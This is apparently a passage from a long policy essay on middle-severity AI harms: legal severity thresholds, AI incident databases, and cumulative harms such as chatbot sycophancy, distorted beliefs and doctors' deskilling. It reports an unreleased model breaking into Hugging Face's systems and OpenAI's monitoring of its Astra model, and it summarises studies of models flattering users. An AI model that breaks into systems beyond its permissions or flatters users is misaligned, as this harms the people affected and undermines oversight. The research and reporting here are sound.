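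The first three cases would fall outside SB 53 even if they were bigger. If the hospital software killed 600 people in one night, the deaths would be numerous enough and part of a single incident, but they would still be accidental. A $300 billion fraud would still consist of separate thefts. OpenAI's definition has no single-incident rule, so a fraud of that size would reach its severity threshold, as would 3,000 deaths linked to a chatbot. But the chatbot deaths would probably not meet the fifth criterion, because they would happen gradually and OpenAI could intervene.

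The result could change if AI agents chose the victims and collected the money without human direction. Their conduct would then count as theft under SB 53, and a court would have to decide whether the whole operation was a single incident. The chatbot case depends partly on criminal law. California treats encouraging suicide as a separate crime from murder, so a chatbot that did so would usually fall outside SB 53's list of crimes.

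Even the pathogen case might not count as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 excludes information that people could have found in substantially the same form elsewhere, and OpenAI's "net new" criterion has a similar effect. If the group could have learned everything it needed from a textbook, the model's help wouldn't count under either document. This is reasonable, since restricting the model wouldn't have prevented the attack.

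The results show that the severity threshold isn't the main obstacle to covering more middle-severity harms in the state laws. Lowering SB 53's threshold from 50 victims to 20 would still leave out the hospital accident, the fraud and the chatbot deaths. OpenAI's threshold, by contrast, is enough on its own to exclude all three.

### Have the rules moved toward the middle?

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, also covered persuasion, but the company removed that category in April 2025. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't meet the new criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release. The framework no longer required OpenAI to test models for persuasion before release.

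The topic partly returned a year later, in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It uses the lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident, and it lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks. But it calls its work on manipulation "exploratory" and sets out no capability tiers for it, though it sets out three for each of the other risks. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations and election interference, so it isn't clear that the framework would cover a lonely user who becomes dependent on a chatbot.

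In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, but only manipulation that could do harm on a severe scale. In April 2026 it added tracking levels for what it calls "less extreme risks", the clearest step toward covering middle-severity harms in either company's framework.

Both companies still start by assessing what a model can do, which is a poor way to detect some cumulative harms. A chatbot with ten times as many users can hurt ten times as many people without becoming any more capable. Capability tests before release would not detect that increase.

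OpenAI's next revision of its Preparedness Framework may not help with this. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework after an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes planned changes to monitoring, alignment and the security of its research systems, but doesn't mention lowering the threshold for severe harm. When OpenAI gave its Astra model the highest rating for cybersecurity risk in September, it was still using the framework's existing "Critical" threshold (*Path to Astra*).

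### The case for a high bar

OpenAI defends its threshold in a footnote, saying that its other safety work covers many smaller harms and that a high bar ensures the worst risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". A team that has to test every new model for dozens of harms may do all the tests badly. A company may also be more willing to accept a burdensome rule if it applies only in extreme cases.

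OpenAI's response to Astra gives this argument some support. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached its critical level for cybersecurity. It began monitoring all of Astra's activity with tools and held many research projects until they met a stricter security standard. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Few companies would accept such delays and extra computing every time a model showed signs of flattering its users.

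But the threshold was only part of the reason for these measures. OpenAI also cites the Hugging Face break-in, which fell far below its definition of severe harm but exposed weaknesses in the research systems that a more dangerous model could have used later. Someone who cares only about catastrophe therefore still has a reason to investigate smaller failures, at least those with the same causes as large ones. This reasoning doesn't extend to fraud or emotional dependence, which may have little in common with a cyberattack on a power grid.

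A second defense is that frontier laws don't need to cover smaller harms because other laws do. Fisher Phillips points out that most state AI laws and proposals concern matters such as bias, discrimination and consumer protection. The RAISE Act explicitly leaves people's other legal duties and remedies in place. If this division of labor works, the three excluded cases aren't neglected.

### How well other laws cover the rest

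The hospital accident has the best coverage of the three. The dead patients' families would know who treated them, and a hospital has insurance and lawyers. A new EU product liability directive will apply to products sold after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. Under the directive, a family could seek compensation from the software's maker without proving that the maker was careless.

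Rules meant to prevent such accidents are less certain. The AI Act requires risk management, reliable data and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and software for choosing job applicants. The duties for hiring software and similar uses were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, with a deadline of August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products. On that timetable, a company could sell high-risk hospital software for almost two more years before it had to meet the new duties, though it would still have to follow existing rules on medical devices.

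Some laws now apply specifically to chatbots. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Users injured because a company breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has a similar requirement, which its attorney general enforces. Ordinary liability law may apply as well. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product-liability claims against Character.AI over her teenage son's death, but the parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

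These laws deal with users one at a time, which suits a family that has read the conversations and suspects the chatbot. They work less well when a chatbot slightly worsens the condition of thousands of people, none of whom can prove it made the difference. From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which will give California a running total of referrals but not of deaths or injuries.

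The fraud has the weakest coverage. The scammers have committed a crime, but they may live abroad, and the average victim has lost $7,500, a lot of money but often too little to justify a lawsuit. Suing the developer would be difficult, because the victim would have to find out which model the criminals used and show that its maker should have stopped them. The EU's new directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. Some countries make banks refund some kinds of fraud, which helps the victims but gives the developer little reason to change the model.

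The defense is therefore right about a medium-sized event with obvious victims, at least once the harm has happened. It is weaker for cumulative harm, and weakest where each person loses money but isn't physically injured. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the AI laws that US legislatures have enacted as "limited in number and reach", with many bills aimed at a particular industry or use. A harm that spreads across several industries can easily fall outside all of these laws.

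### Counting harm over time

Lawmakers could fill the gap with a cumulative trigger, a rule that applies when many separate harms reach a set total. For example, a developer might have to report to regulators when one of its products has contributed to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses within a year. This would keep SB 53's numbers but remove its requirements that the harm come from a single incident and involve a listed kind of conduct.

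Similar rules already exist for other products. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission when three lawsuits over deaths or serious injuries from the same model of product end in settlements or judgments for the victims within a two-year period. In the EU, makers of medical devices must report a statistically significant rise in incidents that aren't serious enough to report individually. The American rule depends on the outcomes of lawsuits and the European one on changes over time, so neither requires a regulator to prove what caused every injury.

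For AI, it would be hard to decide which deaths to count. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and they die by suicide at the world's average rate, roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. About 90,000 users would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect. If the rule counted every one of these suicides, the chatbot would pass 50 deaths in about five hours. If regulators looked for an unusual rise instead, they would almost certainly miss the 300 deaths in the invented case, which would add only one for every 600 that would have occurred anyway. Reviewers would have to examine individual conversations, and they would often disagree about how much the chatbot had contributed.

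A fixed total would also penalize popular chatbots. A chatbot linked to 60 deaths among a billion users would exceed the limit, while one linked to 5 deaths among a million users wouldn't, although its rate is more than 80 times as high. A rule based on rates would correct this but could let a very large company do a lot of damage at a low rate. Regulators would probably need both measures. They would also have to decide whether to subtract deaths a chatbot prevented, for instance by persuading a user to call a doctor.

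Companies could respond by looking less carefully for problems. A developer that reviews conversations for signs of harm will find more cases than one that doesn't, so it would be worse off under a simple count. A developer might also divide a product into several versions so that none reached the total. A similar dispute over counting followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the World Trade Center's leaseholder and its insurers went to court over whether two planes had caused one insured event or two. Juries reached different answers for different insurers.

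How much these problems matter depends on what happens when a product reaches the limit. If the developer only has to investigate and give regulators its data, a rough count is good enough, because a false alarm does little harm. If the developer has to withdraw a chatbot that millions of people use, regulators will need much better evidence that it is causing the deaths, and that evidence could take years to collect when the harm is diffuse.

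## What AI incident records count and what they miss

Any rule based on counting AI harms over time needs records of them. The best known are in the AI Incident Database, which the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Its totals rise every year, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to each record. Together, the totals and ratings seem to show directly how much harm is of middle severity.

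### How an event becomes a record

A record begins with a report, which anyone can submit. The report is usually a news article but sometimes a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's own disclosure. An editor then applies the five tests in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). There must be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, some harm or near miss, and adequate evidence. The causal link is strong enough if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in the same way without the system.

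The bar for harm is low. A wrongly suspended account or a court filing that a lawyer had to correct can qualify, but a routine outage or a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on normally doesn't. A near miss counts if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice.

The editor also checks whether the database already covers the event. Later articles and lawsuits about it go into the existing record, so heavy coverage doesn't inflate the incident count. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four per incident. Editors don't investigate every claim themselves, so a record shows that a source alleged harm, which a court or an engineer may never have confirmed.

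### How the tracker rates severity

The MIT tracker passes each incident to a language model twice. According to Mylius, the model first summarizes the reports, lists the harms they mention and sorts the incident by type of risk and cause. It then rates the severity of each category of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. For this second step it receives only the list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led it to make mistakes. The model also writes a short reason for each decision, so that people can see where it went wrong.

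Mylius's early spot checks suggested that severity ratings for about 20 percent of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points. These differences were more common in categories that depend on the wording of the reports than in those with numerical criteria. On the five-level scale, a two-point error can record a loss of less than $1 million as one of more than $100 million, which moves an incident from below the middle range to well inside it.

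The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately rated ten incidents in ten categories of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, a level conventionally called "fair". They then discussed their differences and settled on joint ratings. Several language models agreed with the joint ratings at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other.

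That is a low standard. The score may exaggerate the reviewers' disagreement, because when almost every rating is "negligible", a few differences can lower it sharply. But counting middle-severity harms depends on the ratings above "negligible", and ten incidents contain very few of them. The initiative plans a larger test and will rate the whole database again with a newer model.

### What the counts contain

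The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and about 150 in 2023, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by the security firm RockCyber. Its numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. The table shows how the database sorted the 1,498 incidents it held on June 10, 2026, as reported in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026).

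| Type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 24 | 2% |

Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by systems that weren't capable or robust enough fell. Part of the change is because deepfakes have become cheaper to make and more convincing. They are also unusually easy to record in the database, because a fake video of a politician is a specific event with a named victim and an obvious role for AI. Overreliance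 on chatbots, which is classified under human-computer interaction, seldom produces an event that can be described so easily.

The totals also depend on what the editors research. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 records that the database added between May and July 2026. Fifteen of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed AI-generated videos around an election there and worked backward through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

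The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on the counting method. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated news monitor that listed about 16,400 incidents and hazards in July 2026, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. One entry is an open letter in which economists warned of job losses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include harm that hasn't happened yet.

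The number of incidents at the middle severity levels depends on the kind of harm. For direct financial loss, Giudici and colleagues report that 1,166 of the tracker's 1,498 incidents were rated negligible and 10 catastrophic. That leaves at most 322, or 21 percent, for the three levels in between. The number of middle-severity incidents is probably lower, because the lowest of those levels covers losses under $1 million and some of the 322 may have no financial rating. An incident can also be rated negligible for one kind of harm and severe for another. The Boeing 737 Max crashes, for example, are rated 4 for physical harm.

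The ten catastrophic ratings are hard to believe. On the expert survey's version of the scale, catastrophic losses start at $100 billion, and few AI failures, if any, have cost that much. Either the tracker uses a much lower threshold or the model made some very large mistakes.

### Why the records can't show neglect

Even perfect ratings wouldn't show whether people neglect middle-severity harms, because a harm enters the database only after a journalist, a lawyer or an official notices it. If they ignored a whole class of middle-severity harms, the database would contain few of them, and those harms would look rare instead of neglected. Testing for neglect requires a measure of harm that doesn't depend on attention.

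Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and news in English, and to underrepresent harm inside private organizations or in routine administration. Atherton, quoted in Booth's TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026), calls the world's reporting on AI harm "a fraction of the lived realities" of the people it affects. A fatal error in hospital dosing software would probably make the news if 40 patients died in one night. If they died over two years in a dozen hospitals, each hospital might settle privately with the families, and outsiders might never learn that software was involved.

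Other harms are excluded altogether because an incident must be a specific event. Editors file a study of a general pattern as an "issue" rather than an incident, unless it identifies particular cases. A gradual loss of skill among radiologists would therefore be an issue at most. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how hard it is to decide what to count when a harm has no clear boundaries. The Dutch benefits scandal is a single record, although it harmed thousands of families and has no obvious start or end date. Counting each family's case as a separate incident would have made this one scandal larger than the rest of the database.

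The tax assistant described earlier, which made 500,000 people overpay by $60 each, shows how incident records can miss a large loss. Reporters are unlikely to write about one person's $60. If an economist found the error in tax data and published a study, a database editor would probably file it as an issue, which wouldn't change the incident count. If a consumer group sued the company, the database would gain one incident because the lawsuit would supply a date and a defendant. The tracker might then rate the loss "substantial" if the reports gave the $30 million total, or "negligible" if they described a typical customer's loss.

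The incidents in real records vary just as widely in size. One record covers a July 2026 error in which Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. Another covers a scammer who imitated a relative's voice and took about $2,000 from one resident of Indore, India. The tax error would cost 15,000 times as much as the Indore scam, but each could count as a single incident.

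### More incidents or more use?

The database also doesn't record how much people use AI, so readers can't use it to calculate a rate of incidents. The number of recorded incidents can rise because journalists report more of them, because people use AI more, or because each use has become more dangerous. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these explanations with methods from epidemiology, which faces a similar problem when doctors report only some cases of a disease.

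Their main example is conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them. They searched the AI Incident Database for matching records, then estimated the real number of such conversations from OpenAI's published figures, ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of chatbot traffic.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
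|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of records rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by only two thirds and the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. Someone who looked only at the records would conclude that chatbots had become far more dangerous. The risk per conversation is also misleading on its own, because it fell while total harm grew.

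The estimates in the table are rough and may be much too high. OpenAI measured how often its models respond badly in especially challenging conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues apply those rates to all conversations of this kind on every chatbot. A bad response also doesn't necessarily injure anyone. But even if the 2025 estimate were a hundred times too high, there would be more than 3,000 harmful conversations for every incident record. The trend is less certain than the gap, because after allowing for errors in their estimates, Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59 percent probability that use grew while the risk per conversation fell.

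### Other ways to measure harm

Mandatory reporting would reveal failures that companies know about but journalists don't. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The act also requires companies that supply or use high-risk systems to report to national authorities. That duty depends on the high-risk rules, which the European Commission has proposed postponing to as late as August 2028. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the two sets of reports go to different bodies, which don't have to combine or publish them.

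California's SB 53 has required incident reports since January 2026, but only for the narrow set of dangers described earlier, and the state doesn't have to publish individual reports. Apart from the EU, California and New York, Mengesha and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a law requiring reports specifically on AI incidents as of May 2026. The existing laws could give officials, at least, a better record of some medium-sized events. They still wouldn't cover the tax error, because no single overpayment is serious enough to report.

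Companies' own figures are better suited to harms too small or too personal for anyone to report. OpenAI has published the share of its weekly users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning. A company also knows how many people use its product, so it can report a rate rather than only a count. But it chooses what to measure, and it can change the definition or stop publishing when the numbers look bad. As of May 2026, Google had not released comparable figures for its Gemini chatbot. Outsiders also can't tell from such figures whether a chatbot made its users' distress worse or users only described their distress to it.

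Insurance claims could help measure the cost of medium-sized failures that never reach the news, such as a faulty automated order that costs a manufacturer $5 million. Insurers have good reason to investigate the cause of a loss before paying for it. However, they keep most claims confidential, may not record whether AI was involved, and in some cases now exclude AI losses from ordinary policies. Claims data would also miss most small consumer losses, because few people are insured against overpaying by $60.

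Health and crime statistics can reveal harm that nobody has traced to AI. Researchers estimate how many deaths or crimes would normally occur and look for an excess. If a hospital chain usually has five fatal overdoses a year and then has 45, something is clearly wrong, even if no one yet suspects the dosing software. The method fails when the excess is small compared with the usual number, as with the 300 chatbot deaths over two years in the earlier example. Among a billion users, the number of suicides over two years would typically vary by about 400 in either direction by chance alone. Researchers would be more likely to detect these deaths if they could compare similar groups with and without access to the chatbot, for example when a company releases it in some regions first.

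Crime statistics also undercount AI harms because many victims never go to the police, and those who do may not know that a scammer used AI. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they couldn't tell whether either was getting worse, partly because failed attacks go unreported. For harms as common as sexual deepfakes, they recommend population surveys. A survey of a random sample of people doesn't depend on news coverage or on victims coming forward, but it can't detect harms that people don't know they have suffered.

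Detecting a slow trend requires measurements from before it began. A hospital that wants to know in 2035 whether its radiologists have lost skill needs to test them without software now, while most of them are still people who learned to read scans unaided. For the same reason, the EPA's science advisers wanted to monitor chemicals before anyone had shown them to be harmful.

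## Harms that add up across millions of users

Incident records are least useful for harms that are rare for any one user but common across all users. Since late 2025, company data and controlled experiments have provided some of the evidence these records lack.

### A tiny rate among 1.2 billion users

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If a chatbot with that many users seriously harmed one in ten million of them each week, a hypothetical rate, it would harm 120 people a week, or 6,240 a year, with no single event to report. If each of them lost $50,000, the yearly total would be $312 million, well inside the middle range of severity. If each of them died, the total would be above that range.

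The risk would look negligible to any one user. Somebody who used the chatbot every week for 50 years would have about one chance in 3,800 of being harmed. The developer would also have trouble noticing the harm. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in ten million, it would have to follow 30 million users for a week, recognize every case of harm and find none.

As with the estimates for conversations about suicide, the total can rise even as the risk to each user falls. If the developer halved the rate while the number of users tripled, the total would reach 9,360 a year.

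### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of distress in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society multiplied two of the percentages by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The last column of the table applies the same percentages to 1.2 billion users, although the true shares may have changed since October 2025.

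| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million | Among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The table counts people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. The rows also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Because the signs are so rare, small detection errors can distort the counts a lot. Suppose only 0.02 percent of users truly showed signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system caught nine in ten of them but also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 other users. It would flag about 0.07 percent of users, the same as the published figure, and roughly three quarters of those would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges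 that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases.

Many of these users would be in distress without a chatbot. In US government surveys, about 1.5 percent of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them was at risk for five weeks, about 0.14 percent of adults would be at risk in any given week, close to OpenAI's 0.15 percent. The match is partly luck, since ChatGPT's users aren't a sample of American adults and many people in despair never mention it to a chatbot. But OpenAI's figure alone is not evidence that ChatGPT makes people suicidal.

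How the chatbot responds matters more. Suppose 1.8 million suicidal people use it each week, and its replies cause one suicide per 100,000 of these users and prevent two. It would then cause 18 deaths a week and prevent 36. The families of the 18 might find the conversations and sue, but nobody would have a record of the 36 deaths prevented. Lawsuits and news reports can therefore make a chatbot that saves lives overall look deadly. A company could make the opposite mistake by counting every referral to a crisis line as a life saved.

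There is some evidence that developers can improve the responses quickly. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on an update in the fall of 2025, which it estimates cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65 percent in conversations about suicide or severe mental illness, and by about 80 percent in conversations that showed emotional dependence. OpenAI set the standards and measured the results itself, and the clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Even if the true improvement was half as large, OpenAI achieved it within a few months.

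### Distorted beliefs and delegated decisions

A chatbot can also mislead people who show no sign of a crisis. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. The paper looked for "disempowerment", in which a user comes to believe something false, adopts a moral judgment that doesn't reflect their own values, or acts against those values.

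To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One version of Claude removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a stronger version rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is limited reassurance, because the scale has only four levels and the most important results concern the top one.

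The model rated 0.076 percent of conversations as having severe potential for distorted beliefs, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. They say "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Still, 0.048 percent of conversations contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018 percent contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some people became convinced that they were under surveillance, then ended relationships or sent angry messages. Others sent a partner a message that Claude had written and regretted it immediately.

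Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. But errors by the rating model could also have made the estimates too high. The 0.048 percent corresponds to only about 720 conversations. If the model wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000, about 300 of those 720 would be mistakes.

The rates may not apply to other chatbots either. About 8 percent of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development. Software development made up about 40 percent of Claude's use, so a chatbot that people use mainly for personal advice could have a much higher overall rate.

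The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, particularly after May. The rise might be due to new models, but users may also have started to confide more, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Users approved of conversations with this potential more often than average, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when they had adopted moral judgments or taken actions that conflicted with their own values, and they often expressed regret in those conversations. A company that relied on complaints would therefore learn about the regretted judgments and actions but not the false beliefs.

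### Flattering advice

Most of the distorted beliefs in Claude's conversations came from the user, and Claude agreed with them. Researchers call excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than the human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51 percent of cases.

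In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. After a single conversation, those with the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25 percent more strongly that they were in the right, were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends, and trusted their chatbot more than the other group did. The experiment measured what people intended to do, not whether they later made up with the other person.

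In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans either to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to have no chatbot. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, and the neutral group at 5.70. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which seems to explain part of their lower satisfaction.

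A difference of 0.19 points is small, but the average doesn't show how it was distributed. Everyone might have become very slightly less satisfied, or one person in ten might have dropped by almost two points while the rest stayed the same. The second possibility is much more worrying because it could mean that some people are losing friends. There is also no accepted way to convert satisfaction points into dollars or deaths, so even a precise estimate for a billion users wouldn't show whether the total harm was of middle severity.

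Other evidence suggests that sycophantic advice may do less damage than people expect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting stock prices and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which offered 63 percent more arguments for their view than against it. Participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they used the chatbot than if they decided alone. If flattery drove people to extremes, they should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected the opposite of what happened.

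The researchers' explanation is that people expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the facts the chatbot provides. When they made the chatbot more sycophantic, it brought people together less but still didn't drive them apart. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable. Among 102 other models, newer ones were no more sycophantic than older ones.

These results are compatible with the less encouraging ones. A chatbot can give an investor new information about portfolios, but its information about a quarrel comes only from the user, who therefore learns little from it that would offset the flattery. The comparisons also differ, and a flattering chatbot can be worse than a balanced one but still better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann compared using a chatbot with not using one, while the results from Cheng and colleagues and those above from Ibrahim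 and colleagues compare a sycophantic chatbot with a more balanced one.

The evidence on whether users want flattery is mixed. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6 percent preferred the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them. People may like a moderate amount of flattery but dislike more, in which case competition would keep chatbots flattering without making them increasingly so.

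### Why tests of single answers miss slow harm

Developers usually test a model by giving it a prompt and grading the answer. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that this method can't detect harms that depend on a long history of use. They use the term "trajectory neglect" for people's tendency to underestimate such harms because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, individual answers and identifiable incidents.

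One example is someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every answer is sympathetic, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who graded the answers one at a time would approve them all. But over many conversations, the chatbot learns which explanations the user accepts, then repeats them, and the user finds it harder to consider any others.

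Social media has a similar problem. Each post in a teenager's feed may be acceptable even when almost all of them show other people's bodies. A chatbot could have a stronger effect because it writes each reply for one person, can ask questions and may remember the answers for months. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and say that the comparison with social media doesn't prove it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants felt steadily closer to a chatbot over several sessions and told it more about themselves, but the study's design couldn't show whether one change caused the other.

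Li and colleagues give two reasons, besides the lack of a striking moment, why slow harms are hard to see. Their causes are uncertain, because a user who becomes isolated may have turned to the chatbot because they were already lonely. They are also hard to measure, because researchers must decide which changes count as harm, over what period and compared with what. Advice is supposed to change people, so a change in someone's beliefs or habits isn't harmful in itself.

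A study of sustained use would therefore have to measure several things separately:

- The chatbot's behavior: for example, whether it grows more certain of one side's story without learning anything new.
- The pattern of use: how often the person returns, what they ask about and how much they disclose.
- The person's life: their well-being, their time with other people, and whether they can still question or refuse the chatbot's advice.

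Researchers would need to record all this before people started using the chatbot and at intervals afterward. Preferably, they would randomly assign people to versions that differed in one respect, such as whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. Simulated users could help test the chatbot's behavior, but not its effects on people. OpenAI now tests its models on long conversations about self-harm, which addresses the first item on the list but not the third.

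Even a good study of this kind would miss rare, severe harms. Researchers need about 400 people in each group to detect an average effect as small as the one on social satisfaction. But if one user in ten million were seriously injured each week, fewer than three people in a group of a million would be injured over six months. Experiments are suited to detecting small changes in many people, but companies have to monitor all their users to find injuries this rare. The drawback is that somebody then has to store and search people's most private conversations.

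The argument about testing is convincing, because no number of acceptable answers can show what months of use do to a person. The claim that vivid catastrophes are partly to blame has less support. Li and colleagues offer no data on it, and a simpler explanation is that grading single answers is cheap and quick. Companies would probably prefer it even if nobody worried about extinction. Li and colleagues also discuss the objection that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. They would require more evidence for a chatbot that acts as a permanent personal adviser than for a tool with one narrow task, which seems a reasonable compromise.

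### A year with companion chatbots

In *Living with AI Companions*, one of the longest studies so far, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so. Those who were still heavily involved a year later spent less time with other people and had lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for their initial well-being.

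The associations were weak, and they don't show that the chatbots caused the decline. The researchers measured time with other people and well-being in the same final survey. Somebody who lost a job or a partner during the year might have seen fewer people, felt worse and talked to a chatbot more as a result. Nearly two thirds of the original participants didn't answer the second survey, and they could have been doing much better or much worse than those who did.

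Experiments show less harm than surveys do. Li and colleagues describe a four-week trial in which Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. The assignments did not significantly affect outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. This would fit with unhappy people seeking out chatbots, though four weeks may also be too short for harm to develop. Another study that Li and colleagues cite found that people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion. Chatbots could relieve loneliness in the short term and still leave people with fewer friends over time.

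### Doctors who get used to help

Loss of skill is easier to measure in medicine, where clinics already record doctors' results. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study in Poland compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), the share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. If the same drop happened everywhere, doctors working without AI would find adenomas in 60,000 fewer people for every million they examined.

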